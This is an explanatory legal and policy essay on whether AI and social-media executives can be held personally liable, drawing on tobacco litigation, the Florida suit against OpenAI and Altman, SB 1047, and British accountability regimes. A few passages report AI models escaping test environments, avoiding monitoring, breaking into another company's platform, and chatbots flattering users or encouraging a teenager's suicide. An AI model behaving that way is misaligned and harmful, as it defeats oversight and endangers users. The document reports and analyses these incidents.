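
New Mexico could in theory pursue Zuckerberg again, since it has not released anyone from liability and one of its judges has now found that he knew about a deception. But the events behind that finding are about a decade old, so time limits might well defeat a new claim over Cambridge Analytica. A claim about child safety would have a better chance.

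Thousands of suits by individuals and school districts are also continuing, according to *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), a statement by the privacy organization EPIC. Meta has settled some of them individually. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sidesteps School Social Media Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Meta settled with a Kentucky school district whose case was about to become the first of its kind to go to trial. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Bansal and Hendrix that Meta hoped the August agreement would curb the addiction lawsuits, but he predicted that it wouldn't.

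The remaining suits are overwhelmingly against companies. Zuckerberg doesn't appear to have been added back to any of the cases he was dropped from in 2024, although the plaintiffs have since obtained many more of Meta's documents. Either those documents don't contain the instruction that Judge Gonzalez Rogers asked for, or the families' lawyers have decided, as most smokers' lawyers did, that they only need to sue a company that can pay in full.

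## Artificial intelligence executives and the tobacco comparison

On June 1, 2026, Florida sued OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and Sam Altman, its co-founder and chief executive. No state appears to have sued a cigarette company's president over deception about the health effects of smoking. The accusations against Altman are also more specific than those that failed against Mark Zuckerberg.

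### Florida's case against Altman

Four of the suit's ten counts allege unfair, unconscionable and deceptive practices under Florida's consumer protection law, including collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. The other six are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Altman is a defendant on every count except fraud. That count concerns company advertising, such as the claim that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", which would be hard to attribute to him personally.

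The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman personally directed ChatGPT's design, safety policies and release, and chose which features went into production. Its most specific accusation concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Florida says OpenAI learned that Google was about to release a competing model, moved its own launch to the day before, and cut safety testing from months to one week. When safety staff asked for more time, Florida says, "Altman personally overruled them."

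Overruling the safety staff would be a particular act with a date and witnesses, and Zuckerberg's accusers had no allegation of that kind. But the complaint cites no source for the allegation. The employee it quotes next objected that "they" had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe, and didn't mention Altman.

Much of the other evidence against Altman comes from an April 2026 article in *The New Yorker*. According to the complaint, he told OpenAI's directors in December 2022 that a safety panel had approved features of a coming model, but the directors then learned that the panel hadn't approved some of them. In 2023 he allegedly told OpenAI's president that, according to legal advice, another model didn't need a safety review. The general counsel replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression". If these accounts are accurate, Altman misled his colleagues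 about safety, which would damage his credibility as a witness but wouldn't prove that he misled customers. He has described himself as "an honest and trustworthy business person".

Florida's strongest claim is under its consumer protection law. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, and a person who "knew or should have known" that it was deceptive can owe up to $10,000 for each violation. Florida therefore doesn't have to prove specific intent or reliance, the two requirements that most protected tobacco executives, but it still has to prove that Altman took part in the deceptive practice.

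The other counts are weaker against him, for the same reasons that product defect and negligence claims were weak against tobacco executives. He also lives in California, so he can dispute a Florida court's jurisdiction over him.

According to Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (2026), attorneys general like consumer protection laws partly because defendants find it hard to move these cases to federal court. Breckenridge's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026) reported that OpenAI had moved Florida's case to federal court and that the state had asked for it to be sent back. The court sent it back in September. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) explains that basing state consumer claims on violations of a federal law was not enough to give the federal court jurisdiction.

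Florida then asked the state court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and from offering ChatGPT to minors. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that the state wants the order to bind Altman too. No ruling on the injunction or on Altman's personal liability has been reported. In *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026), an OpenAI spokesman said the company wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

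Florida also has a criminal investigation of OpenAI. It began in April 2026 and concerns a shooting at Florida State University a year earlier that killed two people, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The Florida Attorney General's Office said prosecutors opened the investigation after reading the accused gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. Prosecutors have not publicly accused Altman of a crime.

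### Families' suits against Altman and Character.AI's founders

Families sued Altman before Florida did. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued him and OpenAI in California, partly blaming the hurried launch of GPT-4o. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organization, has filed 16 complaints against OpenAI with other lawyers. At least one, *Turner-Scott*, names Altman. California's courts are handling many of these cases together, and none is known to have produced a judgment against him.

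Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked on chatbots at Google. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued them, their company and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. A federal judge in Florida let most of her case proceed in May 2025. The founders argued that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them, an argument that a New York tobacco executive might also have made.

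In January 2026, the company, both founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. As with Juul, the case ended before a jury could decide what the founders had done. It did help establish that chatbot companies have fewer defenses than social media companies. Section 230, a 1996 law, protects platforms from many suits over what their users post, but Stan (2026) reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that courts have rejected this defense for chatbots, which write their own answers.

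### Suits against companies alone, and demands for testimony

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate complaints against OpenAI, using the same outside lawyers and many identical passages. Bernard and Hendrix describe these as suits against the company. The states mainly allege that OpenAI told people, especially parents, that its products were safe when they were harmful. They also object to models that flatter users and imitate emotion to keep them talking. Iowa added a count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves. Florida's still appears to be the only state suit that makes Altman's personal liability a central aim.

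Four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco in November. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* names no individuals as defendants, although it extensively quotes Altman, Zuckerberg, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Suing only the companies is sensible because the groups want a court to stop dangerous development, and an order against the companies would also bind their officers.

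The Federal Trade Commission may pose more personal risk to executives than either group of suits. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported. It then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

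Lying in testimony to the FTC is a crime. Prosecutors wouldn't face the doubts about jurisdiction that they had over tobacco and the FDA, because the FTC can clearly investigate deceptive business practices. FTC lawyers can also spend hours asking follow-up questions, which Ron Wyden couldn't do in 1994.

### SB 1047 and the laws that came after it

SB 1047, a bill that California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to certify every year that they were complying with its safety rules. As introduced, the bill required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to sign the certification under penalty of perjury. A developer that claimed an exemption because its model wasn't dangerous would also have had to certify that under penalty of perjury.

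An honest mistake about a model's dangers would not have been perjury, although investors and startup founders objected that programmers could go to prison for failing to predict how somebody would misuse their models. The critics had a better point about the bill's standard, "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause catastrophic harm, because there was no agreed way to measure it. Even an honest executive might reasonably hesitate to swear that a model met it.

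Wiener said that opponents had misrepresented the clause, but he removed it in August 2024 along with several other provisions they disliked. The amended bill replaced criminal penalties with civil ones but still required a senior officer to sign a yearly statement of compliance. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it anyway that September, mainly because it regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them.

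California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in 2025 without the earlier bill's signature requirement. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and prohibits them from making materially false statements about that risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, is similar. The European Union's AI Act regulates "providers" of AI models, which in practice means companies.

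| Law | Personal duty on an executive | Penalty for a false statement |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, original version | Certify compliance every year | Prosecution of the signer for perjury |
| SB 1047, vetoed version | Sign a yearly statement of compliance | Civil penalties |
| SB 53 | None with a penalty | Up to $1 million per violation, paid by the company |
| RAISE Act | None with a penalty | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations, paid by the company |
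| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | None with a penalty | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, paid by the company |

These are small sums for a company like OpenAI, which Florida says is worth more than $850 billion. However, a little-noticed provision of SB 53 requires large developers to give employees an anonymous way to report serious dangers, and to share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. An officer accused in a report doesn't receive it. Tobacco prosecutors struggled to prove that a scientist's findings had reached the company's president, but a company that follows SB 53 creates proof that its employees' warnings reached its officers.

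Walker and Lotz wrote in September 2026 that the federal government was declining to enact limits on AI companies. No known federal AI law imposes a safety duty on these companies' executives.

Securities law is stricter. Before a company can sell shares to the public, its chief executive, finance chief and most of its directors must sign a registration statement. If the statement is misleading about something important, investors can sue the signers personally without proving intent to deceive. A signer can avoid liability by showing that he investigated properly and had good reason to believe the statement. Amodei therefore has a personal legal reason to be accurate in Anthropic's filing, but this duty protects people who buy the shares and gives no claim to people injured by the company's models.

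### What an executive can be shown to have known

For decades, the best evidence about cigarettes stayed in the companies' files and their lawyers' offices. AI companies also hold most of the evidence about their products, including internal tests and records of conversations, but more of it becomes public, and much sooner.

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models and lets METR, an independent evaluator, examine some of the evidence. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was little risk of its models causing catastrophe by pursuing aims that nobody intended. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If one of those models later caused a disaster, Anthropic's leaders would find it hard to claim they hadn't been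 told their evidence was weak.

The review would also help them, because an executive who invites outside criticism and publishes his reasoning looks much less like a fraudster than one who closes a laboratory. But in another assessment that November, METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative about how fast the company's models were improving. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. That may well be a good reason, but outsiders can't check it, just as they couldn't check the tobacco companies' claims of legal privilege.

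Staff are another source of evidence. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Digital Market Reports wrote that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also left and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. A resignation letter is mostly opinion and proves little about what a chief executive knew, but it identifies a witness who could prove more, and the tobacco task force had almost no such witnesses besides Jeffrey Wigand.

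Lawsuits between insiders have helped too. Florida's complaint quotes testimony and diary entries from Musk's case against OpenAI, which went to trial in the spring of 2026. A former director testified in that case about a "toxic culture of lying". But according to the complaint, the inquiry into Altman's conduct that followed his brief removal as chief executive in 2023 produced no written report. Whatever the reason, the lack of a report leaves very little for a later plaintiff to find.

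Securities filings are probably the best evidence of what a company's leaders accepted as true, because those leaders sign them. In November 2026, Anthropic said in its amended filing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. Platkin LLP quotes another passage, in which Anthropic warns that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. No cigarette company told investors anything like this in the 1960s.

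### Whether public warnings help the plaintiff or the defense

The biggest difference from tobacco is that AI executives have warned about the dangers of their technology, while the tobacco presidents said nobody had proved their product dangerous. Both sides in court can use these warnings. Musk compared developing AI to "summoning the demon". Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Amodei put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent.

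Plaintiffs can use the warnings to show that harm was foreseeable, which they need for negligence and especially for punitive damages. Olson (2026), in *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI*, expects the warnings to be "ready at hand" in court and doubts that saying "I told you so" will protect chief executives. The defense can reply that the executives did not conceal the danger, because they announced it to newspapers and the Senate.

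Both arguments depend on which danger the case is about. Altman's remark about superhuman machines doesn't show that he expected a chatbot to encourage a teenager's suicide, so in the Raine case it proves little about foresight and doesn't prove that he was open about the risk to teenagers. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 is better evidence, because in it the company acknowledged that the model might respond to unsafe requests by giving advice on committing crimes. Florida can cite that as proof that OpenAI foresaw the problem, and OpenAI can cite it as proof that it disclosed the problem.

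But few parents read technical reports. Florida alleges that OpenAI deceived parents by telling them ChatGPT was safe for teenagers, and a warning published elsewhere would not make that assurance true. A court would look at what an ordinary customer was likely to understand. Cigarette packs carried a warning from 1966, which later helped tobacco companies argue that smokers knew the risk. A chief executive's interview about human extinction is a much weaker warning, because it doesn't tell parents what might happen when their child uses ChatGPT.

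The companies have also been less open about specific incidents than about the distant future. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases of problematic behavior by AI models, while the public knew of dozens. The behavior included escaping from restricted test environments and trying to avoid monitoring. According to Walker and Lotz, most of the cases investigated so far were not known to have caused real-world harm, so the companies may have had no duty to announce each one. But if an executive had assured customers that this behavior didn't happen, his general warnings about AI would be no defense.

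Florida has tried to treat the warnings as something close to consent. In its injunction motion, the state wrote of OpenAI and Altman, "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). James Uthmeier, the attorney general, added that Altman could join the request if he meant what he had said about slowing down. This is good rhetoric but a weak legal argument, because a chief executive can consistently want rules for every company and oppose an order that stops only his own.

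The warnings probably help plaintiffs more than the defense. They help show that an executive knew of the danger, which tobacco prosecutors could rarely prove, and they rebut only the claim that he hid the danger he described. They don't prove that he took part in a particular wrong. If courts treat every public warning as a confession, however, company lawyers will advise executives to stop giving them, and the public will learn less.

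### Harm that has happened and harm that is forecast

Smoking had already killed large numbers of people when the states sued the cigarette companies. The AI lawsuits combine harms that have certainly happened with claims about whole populations. The first group includes the deaths of Adam Raine and the two people shot dead at Florida State University, though OpenAI disputes that it is legally responsible for the shooting. In the second group, Florida alleges that ChatGPT causes addiction and cognitive decline in teenagers, but it relies on surveys and small studies, which are much weaker than the evidence on smoking. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes one study in which people who used ChatGPT more over four weeks were lonelier, though lonely people may simply use it more.

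Nobody can collect damages for the worst predicted harms because they haven't occurred, so the nonprofits asked only for court orders. Their best evidence comes from recent incidents. In one, in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and broke into another company's online platform, and Platkin LLP says OpenAI took days to notice. This incident supports the claim that companies can't fully control their systems, but it falls far short of showing that a future model will kill large numbers of people.

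When a harm is still only forecast, the conduct, documents and witnesses are recent, so it would be years before AI executives could benefit from the time limits that helped tobacco executives. But until the harm occurs, there may be no victim and nothing to charge except a false statement.

### Connecting one death to one decision

Smokers who sued for fraud usually couldn't prove what they had heard or how it had affected them. ChatGPT's users leave a written record, so a jury can read the answers they received and see when they received them. According to a complaint by a victim's widow, summarized by PPC Land, the gunman at Florida State had more than 200 exchanges with ChatGPT before the attack. She says he learned from it when the student union was busiest.

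The record connects Adam Raine's death to ChatGPT, but a plaintiff suing Altman also has to connect it to a decision Altman made. In the Raine case, that means showing that longer testing would have found the problem, that OpenAI would then have fixed it, and that Adam would have lived. If a jury thought the first was 60 percent likely, and each of the others 70 percent likely given those before it, the chance that all three are true would be only about 29 percent, even though each step is more likely than not.

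The dates make this harder. Adam died in April 2025, eleven months after the launch that Altman allegedly rushed, and OpenAI had updated the model by then. Florida quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", but that admission concerned an update released two weeks after Adam's death, so it doesn't describe the version he used. The quotation therefore helps his parents less than it appears to, though they may have better evidence.

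OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Some of them would die by suicide even if the chatbot always responded well. In the smoking cases, it was known how much higher the risk was for smokers than for nonsmokers, but no comparable figure exists for chatbots.

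OpenAI has further defenses where a user hurt someone else. In one suit over the Florida State shooting, it said it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In three others, it argued that chatbots aren't liable when criminals use factual information, and that ChatGPT isn't a product at all, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The argument about factual information is strong if ChatGPT only repeated what any search engine would show, but weaker if it encouraged the gunman or had enough signs of his plan to make the attack foreseeable. In California, a law in force since January 2026 prevents defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

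State consumer protection claims avoid most of these difficulties. Florida can seek a penalty for each deceptive act without proving that it led to a death. If Altman ever has to pay a penalty, it is more likely to be for OpenAI's statements to parents than for ChatGPT's conversations with Adam Raine.

### A useful product

Cigarettes gave smokers pleasure and relief from a craving that cigarettes had mostly created, so if a court had taken them off the market, the public would have lost little besides tax revenue and some enjoyment. People use ChatGPT to write computer code, to study and to understand a doctor's letter, and the general ability that makes it useful also lets it give dangerous advice. The public could lose much more if a court stopped OpenAI from developing new models, which is a good reason for a judge to be cautious about Florida's request.

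A product's benefits also affect whether a defendant broke the law. To prove that a practice was unfair, Florida has to show that the practice's benefits to consumers didn't outweigh the injury. One of the state's tests for a defective design similarly compares the dangers with the benefits. OpenAI can cite millions of satisfied users in both arguments, and critics quoted by Tech Times warn that broad nuisance and consumer claims could discourage companies from developing products. On the deception count, however, ChatGPT's benefits to children don't matter if OpenAI's assurances to their parents were false.

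## Ways of making executives answer personally, and the evidence on them

Economists have worked out fairly precisely when the law needs to hold executives such as Sam Altman or Mark Zuckerberg personally responsible, as well as their companies. It may not need to if a company pays for all the harm it does, because the company then already has a good reason to keep its managers honest.

### When a fine on the company is enough

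The law professor Reinier Kraakman argued in *Corporate Liability Strategies and the Costs of Legal Controls* (1984) that holding only the company liable is not enough if the company can't pay, if no penalty on it is harsh enough, or if enforcement is too weak. Company liability is still essential, because managers can rarely pay for a large harm. No cigarette company president, for example, could have paid the states $206 billion. In a later review on FindLaw, Kraakman reports broad agreement that making employers pay does more good the further the harm exceeds the employee's own assets.

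*Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1993) examines what happens when a company pays in full for the harm its employees cause but can't punish them enough. In its example, an accident would do $500,000 of harm. Taking care costs an employee $2,000 and cuts the chance of an accident from 4 percent to 1 percent. That is worth doing, because it reduces the expected harm by $15,000. But the worst the company can do to him after an accident is withhold his pay of about $32,000. Taking care improves his chance of keeping that pay by 3 percentage points, which is worth only about $970 to him, so he doesn't take care.

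If the state can also fine him $100,000, he has about $133,000 at stake, including his pay. Three percent of that is $4,000, so he takes care. The company has to pay him more for accepting the risk, but its total cost per employee still falls from $50,000 to $38,000 because it has fewer accidents to pay for.

Polinsky and Shavell would make the company pay whether or not anyone was careless, but punish an employee only for carelessness. An employee who takes enough care then has nothing to fear, and the state rarely has to imprison anyone. They also conclude that fining the company more than the harm it caused doesn't help it control its employees, unless the extra makes up for the times it escapes paying. A company that pays for only one harm in ten should owe ten times the harm when it does pay.

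In this model the company wants its employees to be careful. The cigarette companies paid almost nothing for smokers' illnesses for forty years, so they had no reason to discipline a president who denied the dangers. A personal penalty would have had to work despite the company's opposition, and a company that opposes a penalty will try to undo it. Purdue's board allegedly did this by voting millions of dollars to two executives after they pleaded guilty.

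The model is also a little dated about executives' wealth. Polinsky and Shavell thought that even company presidents were unlikely to be worth several million dollars, except perhaps at very large companies, but Zuckerberg could pay a fine that would bankrupt most of his employees.

### What an executive can expect to lose

A simple formula gives an executive's expected cost from a decision that may later bring liability:

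Expected cost = *p* × *d* × (*S* + *P*)

*p* is the probability of liability, and *d* is a discount for delay, because a dollar lost in ten years matters less than a dollar lost today. *S* is the executive's loss on his shares, and *P* is any personal penalty that neither the company nor an insurer will pay for him.

Meta's August 2026 settlement with the states gives a realistic value for *S*. Hong (2026), in *Meta's $17.1 billion settlement*, calculates that the maximum payment equals 1.17 percent of Meta's $1.46 trillion market value. If the share price falls by that percentage, managers lose $11,700 for every $1 million of Meta stock they own, so those who own none lose nothing.

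Both figures assume that liability is certain and immediate. Suppose instead that when the manager decides, he sees a 50 percent chance of liability in ten years. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, *d* is about 0.61. The table shows his expected cost with no personal penalty and with a $500,000 penalty that he has to pay from his own money.

| Manager | No personal penalty | $500,000 personal penalty |
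|---|---|---|
| Holds $1 million of stock | $3,600 | $157,000 |
| Holds no stock | $0 | $153,000 |

These numbers hold only if Meta pays the full $17.1 billion, investors hadn't already expected the settlement, and the manager keeps his shares. Only about $12.2 billion of that payment is guaranteed. The numbers also leave out damage to the manager's reputation and the risk of losing his job. Even so, a company's payment can matter little to the people who run it. If misleading parents raised the share price by 1 percent, the first manager could gain $10,000 by selling immediately, against an expected cost of $3,600.

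A founder isn't very different. Zuckerberg owns roughly 13 percent of Meta, so his share of the settlement is about $2.2 billion, but that is only 1.17 percent of his stake's value.

The formula also shows why even a large penalty may deter nobody. The table assumes a 50 percent chance of the personal penalty, the same as for the settlement, but the evidence from tobacco suggests the chance is far lower. If it is 1 in 100, the $500,000 penalty adds only about $3,100. If the chance is 50 percent but the penalty comes after 45 years, roughly the longest delay in the tobacco case, it adds about $28,000. Rules that make liability more likely or faster may therefore deter executives more than rules that make it harsher.

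### Signing for the truth

A certification duty makes liability more likely by establishing in advance who vouched for a statement. The best-known example is in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The chief executive and finance chief of every company with publicly traded shares in the United States must sign its annual and quarterly reports. They certify that they know of no important false statement in the report and that they have set up controls to bring important information to their attention. Under a separate criminal provision, an officer who knowingly signs a false certificate faces up to ten years in prison, or up to twenty if he did so willfully.

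Officers sign thousands of these certificates every quarter, but prosecutors have rarely used the criminal provision. The first chief executive to stand trial under it was Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although five of his former finance chiefs testified against him. A judge in a shareholder case, where the standard of proof is lower, later ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.

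The evidence on whether certification changed anything is mixed. In the summer of 2002, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered executives of more than 900 large companies to swear that their companies' accounts were accurate. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem found in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (2007) that share prices barely reacted. Hirtle (2006) found that the share prices of bank holding companies rose slightly when their chiefs certified, perhaps because outsiders find banks' accounts especially hard to judge. Both studies measured how much investors valued the certifications, not whether executives lied less.

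In the tobacco case, a certificate about health would have settled who had approved the companies' claims. The part about controls would have helped even more. Marty Meehan couldn't show that William Campbell had read the 1978 report on nicotine and quitting. If Campbell had signed a statement that he had a system for bringing him such reports, either he would have seen this one or prosecutors could have asked whether the system existed. But they would still have had to prove that he knew the certificate was false, and he could have said he sincerely disagreed with his scientists. SB 1047's original certificate for AI developers would have had the same limit.

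### Naming the manager in advance

Britain went further after the financial crisis. A parliamentary commission complained in 2013 that senior bankers had escaped accountability by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making", a description that also fits the tobacco presidents fairly well. In response, Britain introduced the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which applied to banks from 2016 and later to insurers and most other financial firms.

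The regime makes each firm decide who is responsible before anything goes wrong, as the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) explains. Senior managers need a regulator's approval. Each has a written statement of responsibilities, and the firm must keep a map showing how they fit together. The firm must also make somebody responsible for certain matters, such as its culture and its treatment of whistleblowers. Senior managers have to take reasonable steps in their own areas, and a regulator can fine or ban those who don't. Parliament planned to make managers prove they had done so, but before the regime began it moved the burden of proof to the regulator.

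Some staff below the senior managers could also do serious damage. Their employers, not the regulators, must certify each year that they are fit for their jobs. This differs from the certification an executive gives by signing a statement.

Regulators have punished very few people. In its *Freedom of Information* (2020) response, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices how firms treat customers, counted 34 investigations involving senior managers by September 2020. City AM's *FCA under pressure to close cases into senior management* later reported 68 investigations opened since 2017. Of these, 35 had closed and only two had led to final notices, which impose a penalty.

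Regulators imposed the first penalty on Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, fining him more than £642,000 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower. GRIP's *One senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR* found no other enforcement action in the regime's first seven years. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer about £81,600 over a failed computer migration. His case is a better test of personal accountability because he was fined for failing to take reasonable steps rather than for personal misconduct.

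In a later case, a tribunal in 2025 upheld Staley's fine and ban from the industry for approving a misleading letter to the FCA about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein. Stephenson Harwood's *FCA Decision Notice in the case of Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor* reports that the tribunal found he had approved the letter recklessly. American prosecutors spent years trying to prove that Brown & Williamson executives had knowingly misled the FDA about a tobacco plant. A regulator with powers like the FCA's would have needed to show only that an executive didn't care whether the company's answers were true.

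The law firm Latham & Watkins reports that regulators see the regime as more successful as a deterrent than as a source of penalties. They may be right, but a lack of cases could also mean that nobody enforces the regime. In the Prudential Regulation Authority's evaluation, 94 percent of senior managers said the regime had improved behavior, and about 95 percent of firms saw a positive effect. However, these people were answering their own regulator, and the evaluation had no comparison group. It found that executives lost pay after failures but couldn't establish whether the regime had added to this. UK Finance, the industry's trade body, surveyed 60 senior managers at 25 banks and found less evidence of change among staff lower down, according to Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks*.

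The government is now cutting back the lower tier. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) reports that most of the 58 respondents to its consultation wanted to remove the certification rules from the statute, and some called the certificate a formality. A small minority warned that this could weaken accountability below the top. According to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026), regulators proposed on October 22 to end formal certification for about 139,000 people. The FCA expects this to save firms £229.9 million a year, or roughly £1,650 per person.

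The proposals would also let firms appoint some senior managers by notifying the regulator instead of waiting for approval. The FCA accepts that it could have less information and fewer ways to prevent trouble, and lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* fear that unsuitable people will be appointed. But senior managers would keep their personal duties, the part of the regime that matters most for executives, however they were appointed. The changes need a new law, and the bill was still in the House of Commons in late November (UK Parliament, *Financial Services and Markets Bill*, 2026).

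Rules like the British ones would have addressed the tobacco companies' habit of letting lawyers and trade bodies run their research. In 1978 the office of Lorillard's chief executive complained that the industry had "abdicated" control to its lawyers, but nothing followed. Under the British rules, a named person at Lorillard would have had to answer for that research. The rules would have been harder to apply to the Tobacco Institute's statements, because the Institute was a separate body. They would also have required a regulator with power over who could run a cigarette company, which no American agency had.

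### The Online Safety Act

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 applies a narrower version of this idea to social media and other online services. Ofcom, the regulator, can demand information from a company and require it to name a senior manager responsible for the answer. If the company then commits an offense by withholding the information or lying, the named manager is guilty too unless they took all reasonable steps to prevent it. The most serious of these offenses carry up to two years in prison.

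Managers can also be liable if Ofcom orders specific steps to protect children and the company fails to take them. A prosecutor must then show that the manager agreed to the failure, knowingly allowed it or caused it through neglect. Under these provisions, the crime depends on the company disobeying the regulator, not just running a service that harms children, so its managers get very clear warning.

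Prosecutors don't appear to have charged any manager under the Act, so claims about its effect are still predictions. Executives in California may also doubt that they will ever stand trial in London.

The information offenses would have closely fit the FDA's 1994 visit to Brown & Williamson. The agency would have had clear authority to send written questions about genetically engineered tobacco and require a named manager to take personal responsibility for the answers. The Act would not have covered the Frank Statement or Joseph Cullman's television interview, because neither was an answer to a regulator.

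### Pay, bans and indemnification

Several other rules increase what an executive loses, most directly by taking back pay. Sarbanes-Oxley lets the SEC recover a year's bonuses and profits from selling company shares from a chief executive or finance chief when misconduct forces the company to correct its accounts, even if the executive wasn't personally at fault. Since 2023, companies listed on American exchanges must also have policies to recover excess incentive pay from the three years before a correction. They can't compensate executives for the loss.

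These rules would have recovered nothing from tobacco executives, because the companies' profits were real and nobody had to correct the accounts. A useful rule for hidden harms would have to be triggered by the harm or the deception instead. British banking rules come closer, because they let banks take back bonuses for serious misconduct or failures of risk management. Since 2015, they have let banks do this for years after the award.

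Companies can also choose to penalize their own executives. After Wells Fargo's staff opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the bank's board canceled or took back about $69 million of chief executive John Stumpf's pay, much more than any cigarette company president lost.

Research on pay recovery suggests that executives adapt to whatever the rule measures. Chan and colleagues (2015) found in *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management* that companies with voluntary recovery policies manipulated their accounts less but did more to raise short-term profits through business decisions such as cutting research spending. A company whose executives could lose their bonuses over bad safety results might similarly run fewer safety tests.

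**Bans**, such as the exclusion of Purdue's executives from federal health programs, are hard for a company to insure against or reimburse. Britain disqualifies roughly a thousand company directors a year, mostly people who ran small businesses that failed.

In *The Consequences to Managers for Financial Misrepresentation* (2008), Karpoff, Lee and Martin followed 2,206 people whom American authorities had held responsible for false financial reporting. They found that 93 percent lost their jobs by the end of the enforcement period, and 28 percent faced criminal charges. So executives who deceive investors and get caught often suffer personally. The study doesn't show that bans prevented anyone else's fraud, and it doesn't cover people the authorities never caught.

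A ban could have removed the tobacco executives still in office in 1999, but not those who had already retired, such as Cullman. Stumpf had also been retired for more than three years when a regulator banned him from banking for life.

**Limits on indemnification** stop a company from paying an executive's penalty. American banks can't reimburse an officer for a fine imposed by a banking regulator, or buy insurance that pays it. Polinsky and Shavell would allow insurance if the executive's liability and the company's add up to the full harm, because the executive and the company then bear the cost of any carelessness that the insurance encourages. Tobacco didn't meet that condition, because the companies paid far less than the harm they caused.

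But an indemnification limit would have made little direct difference to the tobacco presidents, because no smoker or government won a judgment or settlement from them for their companies to cover. Such a limit helps only when other rules already make personal liability likely. It might have mattered more in the Meta shareholders' suit, which insurers paid $190 million to settle.

### Whistleblowers and safety research

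The federal tobacco investigation was very short of insiders, and one way to get more is to pay them. The SEC gives whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of what it collects in cases worth more than $1 million, and it has paid out more than $2 billion. But it pays only for evidence of securities violations, so a scientist who knows that a product hurts its users gets nothing unless the company also misled investors.

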